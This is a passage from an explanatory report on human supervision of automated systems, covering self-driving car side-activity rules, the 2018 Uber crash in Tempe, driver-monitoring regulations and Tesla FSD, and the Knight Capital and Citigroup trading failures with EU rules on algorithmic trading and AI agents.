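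A German court could avoid that result by reading "obvious" narrowly, to cover only what a driver would notice without watching, such as a violent lurch or heavy hail on the roof. The driver could then read or listen to music at moderate volume. But she would have to guess how a court would interpret the word, so a cautious driver would keep looking up.

British users also have some duties without a request. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders, a trade body, gave the Law Commissions the example of a small fire inside the car. The Commissions agreed that the user should deal with it, since putting out a fire is not part of driving.

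### A list or an open standard

The best argument for an open standard such as Germany's is that it adds a layer of protection. Sensors and software will sometimes miss a flood or a police officer's signal, and a person who notices ought to act. The Law Commissions replied that lawmakers might base such duties on what the system cannot do instead of on what a distracted person can do, and that companies could use them to blame customers for the system's failures. A duty to act unprompted also encourages the sudden interventions that Recommendation 5 is meant to prevent. Britain gives up some of this protection, because a user-in-charge who sees the flood may take over but has no legal duty to do so.

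Uncertain evidence also favours an open standard. If Kinnear and colleagues could not determine from 40 papers which activities are safe, an official list would contain mistakes, and drivers would trust it anyway. The Law Commissions dealt with this by starting with strict bans that ministers could relax. That seems safer than leaving the judgement to drivers, who would have even less evidence. It works less well for approved activities, because withdrawing a permission people are used to is harder than granting a new one.

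One argument for a list is that even specialist organisations in the 2021 consultation could not tell from the draft what drivers were free to do. Another is fairness, because a driver who may face prosecution should be able to find out in advance what is illegal. The Law Commissions criticised an Australian proposal that users retake control "without undue delay" for this reason, since it is hard to say how much delay is undue. An objection is that few drivers would read a list in the Highway Code, but a car could display it whenever the driver switches on the feature.

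Britain's combination of a few firm bans and a general duty to be ready fits the evidence better than a long list of bans or a general duty alone would. The bans cover phones, which delay takeovers and keep playing afterwards, and films are allowed only if the car can stop them. Magazines are the main gap, because they are popular, the car cannot interrupt them, and no specific rule covers them. The evidence that the Department for Transport gathered for its new rules may not close this gap, because the department asked whether to lift any existing bans on side activities but not whether to add one.

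## Cars whose driver must keep watching

Until Britain lists a car as self-driving, all British drivers whose cars steer themselves must keep watching the road, as must anyone using partial automation (Level 2) elsewhere. The rules are short because these drivers may do almost nothing that is forbidden to ordinary drivers. It is harder to get people to keep watching a car that rarely needs them, and in one of the best-documented failures the driver was an employee whose job was to watch.

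### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software did all the driving on mapped routes. Because it was still under development, an operator sat in the driver's seat to keep constant watch and take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which draws on the car's data and camera footage.

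| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Travels at 44 mph | Looks down at the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and discards her earlier positions at each switch | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Predicts that she will be partly in its lane and plans to steer round her | Still looking down |
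| 1.2 | Predicts a collision, but holds off braking for one second and gives no alert | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding off | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches its automation off as she steers | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | Hits the pedestrian at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

Uber had programmed the one-second delay so that false alarms would not make the car brake hard for no reason. During that second, the operator was supposed to recognise a real emergency by herself. When the alert came, she had 0.2 seconds to respond.

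Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time, almost 11 minutes, looking down towards where she had put it. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking, which is probably too low. Investigators subtracted the 2.1 seconds that the car needed to stop, but a braking car covers only about half the distance it would cover in that time at a steady speed. At the braking rate the police measured, the car could have stopped from 44 mph in about 21 metres, a distance it covers in 1.1 seconds at that speed. Full braking could therefore have begun as late as 1.1 seconds before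 the impact. The actual operator looked up just too late for this, but an attentive one would have had about 3 to 4.5 seconds to react.

### Why the phone ban failed

Operators had to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. Uber banned them from using phones and could dismiss them for it, and Arizona law prohibited drivers from watching video. A stricter list of banned activities would have added nothing, since the operator was already breaking both the company's rule and the state's.

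Uber also gave operators a reason to look away from the road. They could use a tablet on the dashboard to tag unusual events outside, odd behaviour by the software and equipment faults. Tagging took only one or two touches while the car was moving, and operators were supposed to do it as soon as they safely could. If an operator took over from the software, two icons appeared for 10 seconds so that the operator could record how serious the situation had been.

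The operator told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet just before the crash. The tablet's data showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes and that it had displayed nothing requiring a response. Her phone lay below the tablet, out of the camera's view. When an employer requires operators to glance at a screen, forbidden glances are harder to spot. A manager who watched the video would have seen her looking down and might have had trouble telling whether she was working.

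Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road from the driver's seat while the other tagged events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, saying that the tablet had made tagging simple enough and that the change let it put more cars on the road. This gave the driver an extra task and left nobody else in the car who could have noticed the pedestrian or the television show.

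The camera was the only remaining way to check on operators. Uber told the NTSB that managers occasionally checked the videos, usually after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. They dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although under company policy phone use was supposed to lead to dismissal. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at this operator's videos before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, had never received a reprimand, and had earned a performance reward a few months earlier.

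The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor oversight, the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing among the contributing factors. Arizona prosecutors charged only the operator. They decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber, and they charged her with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

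### What a better rule would have changed

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two. It also installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. That system would have responded to the 26.5-second look with a chime and a report more than 20 minutes before the crash. A supervisor who read the report promptly could have telephoned the car or ended the drive. An early report seems a more dependable safeguard than a chime in the last few seconds, because it doesn't require the driver to react almost instantly.

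Changing the fallback might have helped most. The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, but Uber's engineers had switched it off during automated driving because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, even if the operator did nothing. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo assumed its sensors worked perfectly, so these results are optimistic. But Thatcham Research, the British vehicle safety centre, repeated the scenario on a track with a dummy, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially.

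Uber later solved the radar problem and left Volvo's braking on. From the start, a rule for test cars could have forbidden companies to disable an emergency system unless they had installed one at least as good. Such a rule would have protected the pedestrian wherever the operator was looking.

### What UN Regulation 171 requires

Ordinary drivers have no supervisor to telephone them, so the car has to check on them. UN Regulation 171 sets the requirements for these checks in partially automated cars. Like Regulation 157, it applies to manufacturers and leaves drivers' duties to national law.

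The regulation requires manufacturers to design the car to discourage any activity "over and above those permitted for manual driving". It doesn't list side activities itself, so the limit depends on each country's rules for ordinary cars. For example, where a driver may drink coffee but not read a magazine at the wheel of an ordinary car, the same applies in this one.

A camera must follow the driver's eyes, or the position of her head if it can't see them. If she looks away and doesn't look back, the car must respond by the times in the table, which come from the original 2024 text. The distances assume a steady 130 km/h.

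| Time since she looked away | What the car must do | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Ask her to look at the road, normally with a sound or vibration as well as a visual signal | 181 m |
| 8 seconds | Intensify the request, always with a sound or vibration | 289 m |
| 13 seconds | Tell her to take control immediately | 469 m |
| 18 seconds | Begin to bring the car to a safe stop | 650 m |

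Five seconds is a long time for a driver to look away when nobody else is responsible for watching the road. American guidelines for in-car screens, which Vasta and Biondi cite in the meta-analysis described below, treat single glances of more than 2 seconds as a sign of distraction. The regulation sets only the latest time for a warning, so a manufacturer may warn the driver sooner.

A driver monitored by the camera may also count as attentive after looking back at the road for only 0.2 seconds, although the required time depends on the situation. Manufacturers must have some way of dealing with repeated short glances away, but the regulation sets no limit on their number. Looking at the instruments counts as looking away, which it does not under the 2026 rules for automated driving.

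If the car starts to stop itself more than once because the driver keeps ignoring its warnings, it must not let her switch the system on again during that trip. The car also must not begin a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, while it is warning her to pay attention. The United Nations text acknowledges that the monitoring cannot directly detect a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

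### Hands off the wheel

The original regulation also required the driver to hold the wheel. After 5 seconds without her hands on it, or 10 if the camera could confirm that she was watching the road, the car had to prompt her to put them back. Governments have since adopted an amendment, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), that lets some systems skip the prompt and start manoeuvres themselves. By November 2025, BMW had become the first manufacturer in Germany to gain approval under the regulation for a hands-off system, according to Robotics & Automation News (2025).

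In January 2026 a UN working party backed further changes. According to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), by the road safety campaign group ETSC, these would let a car overtake without asking the driver and let the driver take her hands off the wheel on motorways but not elsewhere. ETSC called the technology risky. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Norway's representative welcomed the improvements to driver monitoring but thought the changes might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

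Norway's concern is reasonable. A driver who steers has to look at the road, and one who has to approve each overtaking manoeuvre must at least think about the traffic now and then. When she no longer has to do either, she still has the same legal duty to watch, but no driving task helps her fulfil it. Keeping her attentive then depends almost entirely on the camera.

### Distraction warnings in every new European car

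European lawmakers have also required cameras in cars with no automation. New models sold in the European Union have needed a distraction warning system since July 2024, and all new cars have needed one since July 2026. At 50 km/h or more, the car must warn a driver who looks down for longer than 3.5 seconds. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is 6 seconds.

The system warns only the driver, who can put up with the noise and keep looking at her phone. EU law forbids the system to share its data with third parties and requires the car to delete the data immediately after processing. This protects drivers' privacy, but it rules out the kind of report to a supervisor that Uber introduced after the crash.

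The Tempe crash shows how much a second or two can matter. The operator looked down about 6 seconds before the impact, while the car was travelling at roughly 70 km/h. A warning after 3.5 seconds would have sounded 2.5 seconds before the impact and left her about 1.4 seconds to look up, see the pedestrian and brake fully, which is barely enough. A warning after 5 seconds, the latest that Regulation 171 allows, would have come when she was already looking up.

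Neither limit would have caught most of her glances. Sixteen of the 23 in the last three minutes lasted less than 3 seconds. To detect that pattern, a car has to add up the time a driver spends looking away instead of timing each glance separately.

### What drivers do when the car steers

The operator who was watching a television show is a single case. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 41 studies with 1,482 participants to find out whether partial automation changes drivers' behaviour more generally. Each study compared manual driving with partial automation; 19 took place on real roads and 22 in simulators.

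The table gives the effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A positive number means drivers did more of the behaviour with the automation on.

| Measure | Effect of partial automation | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | −0.04 | −0.15 to 0.08 |
| Looking away from what matters for driving | +0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 |
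| Side activities, all studies | +0.28 | 0.05 to 0.51 |
| Side activities, simulators only | +0.76 | 0.48 to 1.03 |
| Side activities, real roads only | +0.11 | −0.07 to 0.29 |

The result for gaze is the most reliable. Vasta and Biondi found no sign that researchers had left studies with weak results unpublished, and the effect did not differ significantly between simulators and real roads. Some of the extra looking was at the instrument panel, where drivers may have been checking what the automation was doing. But they also looked more at things outside the driving scene, by 0.40 standard deviations.

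The evidence on side activities is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The overall increase comes mainly from three simulator experiments, and the difference on real roads was too small to distinguish from chance. There were also signs of publication bias, so the true effect may be even smaller. People in a simulator risk nothing by picking up a phone, which could explain why they do it more.

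Even if the average effect on real roads is small, the problem may grow with experience. In two studies in the review, drivers who were used to partial automation did more side activities with it on, or looked longer at an additional task. Another study recorded ten drivers over four weeks. They did no more side activities overall with the automation on, but they handled their phones more in the later part of a drive. The samples are small, but all three studies suggest that drivers become less careful as they get used to the system, which a single session with a new user cannot show.

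The workload result is harder to interpret. If supervising left drivers with much less to do, they should have reported or shown a lower workload, and on average they didn't. Vasta and Biondi still suggest that drivers look away because they are bored and want to bring their workload back up. That could be true if the drivers had already raised their workload before anyone measured it. Alternatively, watching a machine may be both tedious and tiring, which would fit the research on the vigilance decrement. In either case, the results don't support the idea that a supervising driver has attention to spare for her messages.

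### Texting in a Tesla

Tesla has come closer than any other large manufacturer to telling drivers they may use a phone while supervising. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, changes lanes and handles junctions, but it is still a Level 2 system.

At Tesla's annual shareholder meeting in November 2025, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company would look at the safety statistics within a month or two. He added that "we will allow you to text and drive", according to TeslaMagz's *Musk pushes texting on FSD as software grows*. On 4 December, an owner asked on X whether version 14.2.1 of the FSD software already permitted longer phone use. Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes", according to EVXL's *Elon Musk Says Tesla FSD Allows Texting While Driving Despite 49-State Ban* (2025).

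Musk can't give drivers permission to text. Texting at the wheel is illegal in every American state except Montana. Police forces in Arizona, New York and Illinois told Business Insider that phone bans still apply when drivers use driver assistance, according to Guessing Headlights' *Musk Says You Might Text While Tesla Drives*. Tesla's own manual for the Model Y told drivers not to use phones with Autopilot, the company's more basic system, Fortune (2025) noted. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Allows Texting While Using FSD In Certain Situations* (2025) points out that Tesla does not accept liability for what happens while the driver is texting, whereas Mercedes accepts liability while its Level 3 system is driving.

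In practice, the change is in how soon the car warns the driver. A camera watches her face, and five violations can lead Tesla to suspend her access to FSD. If the software now allows longer looks at a phone when traffic is light, she will learn from experience how long she can look without a warning. She will probably be guided more by that experience than by the manual, and any software update can change the limit.

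American regulators divide the problem much as the two UN bodies do. States make the rules for drivers, and their police can fine someone for texting but can't change how the camera works. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, can seek changes to the car. In 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million vehicles so that Autopilot would do more to keep drivers attentive.

NHTSA has two open investigations of FSD. It began one, covering 2.9 million cars, in October 2025 after more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a series of crashes. It escalated the other, covering 3.2 million cars, in March 2026 over concerns that the system may fail to detect problems or warn drivers in poor visibility. Neither investigation, as described in Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026), is about permission to text.

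Some drivers now go further than using their phones. *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, 2026) reports that by August 2026 owners were posting videos of themselves sleeping, playing games and watching television while FSD drove. NBC News found 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. In September Raja Krishnamoorthi, a member of Congress, cited those videos in a letter asking the transport secretary whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's monitoring on drivers who wear hats or sunglasses to defeat it, or whose camera is blocked.

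Tesla says both systems require "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel, according to Claims Journal. That is hard to reconcile with Musk's reply about texting. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) reported further deaths, based on filings to NHTSA. The system that was on did not necessarily cause the crash, and the driver was not necessarily looking at a phone. Both are difficult to check because the public sees only redacted records.

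### Whether cameras can keep a driver watching

The NTSB concluded from decades of research that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. It also noted that the less often a system fails, the more its supervisor trusts it and the less likely she is to notice when it does fail. Suppose an update halves the number of failures, but drivers miss twice as large a share of them. The number of missed failures then stays the same. If the share they miss less than doubles, the update still makes the car safer. But the research shows that as automation improves, a manufacturer can't count on the driver to remain as good a safeguard as before.

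Manufacturers can reply that the drivers in much of that research had no camera watching them. Tesla offers the most detailed version of this argument in *Article 39*, its case for an exemption from parts of Regulation 171 so that it can sell FSD in Europe. *Article 39* describes warnings that escalate to an instruction to take over immediately, after which the car slows to a stop. It also reports that the monitoring system had issued a warning in the preceding 7 seconds for only 2.5 per cent of 513 million lane changes in North America. Tesla takes this as evidence that drivers were highly attentive.

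The figure measures how often the camera issued a warning, not how attentive drivers were. If Tesla sets the camera to allow more phone use, warnings will fall even if drivers are no more attentive. A better test would have independent observers judge attention from cabin video and compare their judgements with the warnings. Tesla also reports that over 90 per cent of drivers in its European engineering cars made at least one relevant check before crossing the lane line. But those drivers worked for Tesla, and a look at the car's screen counted as a check.

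Tesla reports 40 to 69 per cent fewer major collisions per mile with FSD than when people drove Teslas manually with active safety features such as emergency braking. The company acknowledges that it could not adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or driving difficulty, so the difference may arise because people used FSD when driving was easier. Even if the whole difference were real, it would reflect both the software's skill and the driver's attention, and a car that drives well could produce the same figures with a driver who was barely watching.

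Regulation 171 forbids the car to begin a manoeuvre while it is warning the driver to pay attention, and one of the exemptions Tesla requested would let FSD do so. This can be useful, for example when the lane is about to end. But the car could also start overtaking a lorry while its driver was reading a message, even though its camera had detected that nobody was supervising.

Cameras probably help with long lapses in attention. Unlike the operator in Tempe, a driver has a reason to look up if she knows the car will warn her after a few seconds and lock her out if she keeps looking away. Cameras are much less useful against short glances away from the road, or for drivers like those in the first section who crashed on a test track while looking straight ahead.

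There is a strong case for banning phones under partial automation, because the driver may get no warning of a hazard beyond what she sees herself. Enforcing the ban with an in-car camera is better than relying on drivers to comply or on police to spot them. But a regulator who approves such a car should assume that its driver will sometimes miss a hazard even when the camera works properly, and should test what the car does then.

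## Supervising trading algorithms

A trading algorithm decides some part of an order to buy or sell, such as its timing, price or size. Its supervisor is usually a trader, who sets limits before it starts, watches the orders it sends and the positions they build up (what the firm owns or owes as a result), and stops it if something goes wrong. Like the driver of a partially automated car, the trader may go for long periods without having to intervene. The car eventually stops if its driver ignores every warning. But a trading algorithm normally keeps trading until it reaches a limit or somebody stops it. Stopping it doesn't reverse the trades it has already made. To undo them, the firm has to make opposite trades at whatever prices the market then offers.

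### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a mistake in installing software. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator.

The fault was in Knight's router, a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had originally stopped Power Peg once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which could now keep sending orders indefinitely if it was switched on.

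In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's servers to prepare for a New York Stock Exchange programme that started on 1 August. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight had no procedure for a second person to check the work. The setting started the new code on seven servers but still started Power Peg on the eighth.

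Knight had a warning before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that referred to the router and to an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight therefore had almost an hour and a half to find one server with the wrong code, which was probably plenty under the time-budget condition in the first section. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, staff generally didn't read them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

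After the market opened, 212 customer orders set off Power Peg. Over about 45 minutes the router sent millions of orders, which led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't own.

Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened, in an account that was supposed to hold no more than $2 million. However, their monitoring screen didn't display the limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where these trades came from.

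Knight's technology team tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, which started Power Peg on those servers too. Knight gave its staff no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. A ban on side activities would have made little difference after 9:30, because staff were already looking at the problem but didn't know what it was or when to stop trying to fix it.

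### The cost of each minute

The $460 million loss over 45 minutes averaged about $10.2 million a minute. The table applies this average to faster responses.

| Time until trading stops | Trades made | Unwanted positions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 7,400 | $12 million | $0.9 million |
| 1 minute | 89,000 | $148 million | $10 million |
| 10 minutes | 890,000 | $1.5 billion | $102 million |
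| 45 minutes (actual) | 4 million | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

A one-minute response would have saved about $450 million, and a ten-minute response about $358 million. These estimates are rough because Knight didn't lose money at a steady rate and realised the loss later, on the positions it had built up. The early minutes probably cost less than average, since the failed repair increased the number of faulty orders and Knight's own trading moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

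Even a one-minute response would have been fast, because Knight's staff had to work out which of several systems was producing the trades. Most people in the driving experiments took control within several seconds, but they knew what the alarm meant and which controls to use. At the average rate, Knight's account passed its $2 million limit in less than a second. If Knight had set the router to stop sending orders automatically at that limit, the loss would probably have been very small.

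The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, already required American brokers to have controls that prevent orders from exceeding preset financial limits. Knight had an automatic shutdown of this kind for some strategies of one trading group, but not for the whole firm. In October 2011, it had also lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks mistakenly traded on test data, and had responded by fixing that particular system. Knight paid a $12 million penalty over the 2012 failure. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

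### What EU law requires of the monitors

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) is the EU's technical standard for firms that use trading algorithms, and has applied since January 2018. It requires the trader in charge of an algorithm to monitor it in real time whenever the firm is sending orders. The firm's risk management function or an independent risk control function must do the same. The independent monitor may work for another company, but must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge the trader's decisions.

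The regulation divides the work between machines and people as follows.

| Situation | What the system must do | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| An order exceeds a limit on price, value or volume | Block or cancel it | Approve any exception, with a check by risk management |
| A strategy has run a preset number of times | Switch itself off | Decide whether to switch it on again |
| Trading looks unusual | Alert the monitors within five seconds | Respond "in a timely manner" and correct the problem if necessary |
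| An emergency | Allow the firm to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately | Decide whether to cancel them |

The last row describes a kill switch, called "kill functionality" in the regulation. Compliance staff must always have either direct access to the switch or contact with someone who does. The firm must also have a policy on when to use it, which Knight's staff lacked. The regulation doesn't specify what the policy should contain.

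The five-second deadline applies only to the alert. At its average rate, Knight would have made 7,400 trades in that time. The regulation sets no deadline in seconds for the person who receives the alert. According to its introduction, action should follow as soon as possible, allowing for "a reasonable level of efficiency and expenditure".

The trading regulation does not limit what else people may do while monitoring algorithms. A firm must employ enough people with the right skills, but one person may monitor any number of algorithms while answering emails or taking calls, as long as the monitoring happens. UN Regulation 157 requires a car to check repeatedly that its driver is available, but the trading regulation does not require an algorithm to check that anyone is there. The firm must instead test its contact procedures periodically and ensure that regulators and exchanges can always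 reach the people monitoring the algorithms.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, comes closer to restricting side activities. In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), ESMA expects the independent monitor not to be directly involved in the trader's activity. This protects the monitor's independence but doesn't keep her attention on the trading, so she could spend the morning answering questions from the firm's clients and still comply.

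### Citigroup and the 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion. Two regulators fined the firm: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in British markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that oversees the soundness of large financial firms. Each describes what followed in its *Final Notice* (2024).

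The trader checked the order, but a price feed had failed and the software had substituted a price of −1. The box the trader looked at therefore showed −58,000,000, which was the expected number apart from the minus sign. Other boxes on the same screen showed the order's actual total.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, only 18 of them visible without scrolling. The trader could override all the "soft" warnings at once without reading them, and did. The warning about the order's total size was at the bottom of the list, and because of the missing price it said only that the total could not be found. A confirmation box then showed the correct value of what remained of the order, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". Developers who approve a coding agent's commands can also fall into the habit of approving without reading.

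Automatic controls stopped most of the order. "Hard" blocks, which traders cannot override, removed $248 billion before the confirmation box appeared. Missing data and closed markets removed another $7 billion. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm that spread its sales over the day, and further controls suspended $163 billion of that while the algorithm was trading. The firm sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake and lost $48 million. About $25 billion of orders were still free to trade when the trader cancelled them, so a faster algorithm would have sold far more.

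The people whose job was to monitor the trading did much less.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 08:48 | The desk that monitors internal orders hands over to another desk because of planned leave |
| 08:56 | The trader overrides the warnings and confirms the order |
| 08:56:40 to 08:56:46 | The covering desk's system displays 284 alerts about very large orders |
| Next few minutes | A European share index falls by just over 4 per cent |
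| 09:07 | The trader notices an unexpected position in a risk system |
| 09:10:30 | The trader cancels the order after several attempts |
| 09:31 | The independent monitoring team emails the covering desk |
| About 13:30 | The team has had no reply and follows up |

The covering desk normally looked after orders from outside clients. While the market was falling, it was answering clients' questions about the fall, calling other trading desks and searching the news for a cause. Its own monitoring system showed the cause, linking the alerts to a single trader. The desk learned of the firm's part in the fall only when a senior manager told it, after the trader had cancelled the order.

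This is the clearest case in finance of a side activity coinciding with a missed alert, and the activity was part of the desk's job. Uber had similarly given its test drivers a tablet to attend to. The notices don't establish that the client calls caused the failure. The desk was covering unfamiliar work and might have missed the alerts even on a quiet morning. How the alerts appeared may also have mattered. In 2018 the same monitoring system did not rank alerts by value or urgency, and the desk overlooked a rejected sell order until it was too late to trade, which cost $2.7 million.

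Citigroup had set up its independent monitoring team in 2018 because regulators required one. On the day of the mistake, the team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, so the team missed most of the problem. The firm had the two sets of monitors that the rules require, but neither stopped the order. The trader who made the mistake found it while checking whether a junior colleague had recorded a different trade correctly.

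The loss averaged about $3.5 million a minute over the 13 minutes and 50 seconds of trading. Noticing the position took most of that time. If the covering desk had telephoned the trader at once and the trader had cancelled the order within two minutes of the first sale, the loss would have been about $7 million at the average rate. The three and a half minutes between noticing the position and cancelling the order cost about $12 million at that rate, so a kill switch that works at the first attempt is worth having.

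The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls in earlier years, fined it £33.9 million. Like the SEC in the Knight case, both regulators penalised the firm in these decisions and not the people who missed the warnings. By contrast, Arizona prosecutors charged only the operator after the Tempe crash. Penalising the firm makes more sense where it decides how many alerts a monitor receives and what other work she has to do.

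### What limits can do and what people must decide

A computer can check an order against a limit before sending it, so a limit can prevent a loss that a person could only cut short. The FCA found that a hard block on the total value of a basket of shares would have prevented the Citigroup incident entirely. The firm had had such a block on its New York desk since 2013 and added one in London 11 days after the incident.

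ESMA's briefing says traders should not be able to override a hard block or get round it by splitting a large order into small ones. It also says firms should compare the total of those small orders with the customer's original order. That check would have stopped Knight's router as soon as it had traded more than a customer had asked for.

A soft block warns the trader, who can override it. ESMA recommends that overriding one take some effort, such as re-entering the order's details, and that several soft warnings together alert the monitoring staff. Retyping the order might have made the Citigroup trader notice the wrong box, and would at least have been harder to do without thinking than clicking once.

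Hard blocks cannot replace judgement, because they must allow the largest legitimate order. London set its new block at $4 billion, so an order of $3.9 billion would pass, even though that is 67 times what the trader meant to sell. Other limits might catch such an order, but a person still has to decide whether an unusually large order below the hard limit is a mistake.

People also have to keep the limits working. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a share when its price moved too far. The firm loosened it from 5 to 15 per cent during the market turmoil of March 2020 and didn't review it again until after the incident. Between January 2020 and February 2021, its traders changed another limit 985 times without the approval that company policy required. In May 2021 a software fault, undetected for four months, left a control in the firm's order router switched off. The router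 sent more than a million orders to an exchange in half an hour before staff cancelled them manually. It was the exchange that noticed the problem. In all these cases, supervision would have been most useful before trading began, when nobody was under time pressure.

Deciding to shut down a whole system is harder to automate than blocking an order, because stopping can cause losses too. The Citigroup trader was selling shares to offset the risk of a client's trade. If the order had been correct, an automatic shutdown partway through would have left the firm exposed to a fall in prices. The EU regulation requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading, and someone has to judge how to do that. A kill switch cancels only orders that have not yet traded, so a person must also decide what to do with the remaining positions.

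It is probably best for the machine to pause at a limit and for a person to decide what happens next, because the pause gives the supervisor time to think. A driver has to understand the traffic before her time runs out, but a trader whose algorithm has already stopped can spend an hour finding the fault, and the only risk is that prices move against the positions she still holds. Knight's staff left the router connected while they looked for the fault. A simple instruction to disconnect whenever an account passed its limit would have let them contain the problem before they understood it.

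Firms could also have an algorithm stop sending new orders if no monitor acknowledged a serious alert within, say, 30 seconds. The EU regulation doesn't require this. It would make it less dangerous for monitors to do other work, because the algorithm would pause after a missed alert instead of continuing to trade. But it would also stop some algorithms that were working properly when a monitor was slow to answer, so firms would need to reserve it for alerts that are rarely false.

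Restarting needs at least as much care as stopping. Under the EU regulation, an algorithm that has switched itself off after too many repetitions stays off until a designated member of staff re-enables it. At Citigroup, the desk that monitored internal orders could release suspended orders back to the market. If releasing them is as easy as overriding 711 warnings, a tired or busy employee can undo an automatic suspension in a second. The EU regulation guards against this for blocked orders by letting firms send them only in exceptional circumstances and after a check by risk management. Firms would do well to require a second person to approve restarts too.

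### AI trading agents

The algorithms at Knight and Citigroup followed instructions that people had written, but newer systems choose more of the strategy. According to ESMA's briefing, some firms now use AI, including generative AI, to produce signals that conventional algorithms turn into orders, "often directly with no human intervention". ESMA expects firms to account for the full range of these signals when setting limits, even if the AI sometimes responds differently to the same data. It also suggests that firms consider retesting after retraining a model, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large change that nobody has tested.

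The existing rules on algorithmic trading still apply. A firm can't avoid them by having a trader approve each order, because ESMA counts trading as algorithmic whenever a computer has determined part of the order for purposes other than routing or processing it. However, ESMA's briefing is not binding, and it adds no rule on how closely a person must watch an AI system or what else that person may do at the same time.

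American guidance is less specific. The *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from FINRA, which oversees American brokers, lists AI agents acting "without human validation and approval" among the risks to investors and markets. It suggests that firms consider where to put a "human in the loop", how to track what agents do, and how to restrict their actions. A later post, Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, says FINRA's members are beginning to explore several kinds of agent, including "trade execution agents", which analyse the market, devise strategies and carry out trades with varying degrees of human oversight. The post creates no new requirements, so each firm still decides how much oversight is enough, subject to FINRA's general rule that a firm's supervision must be reasonably designed.

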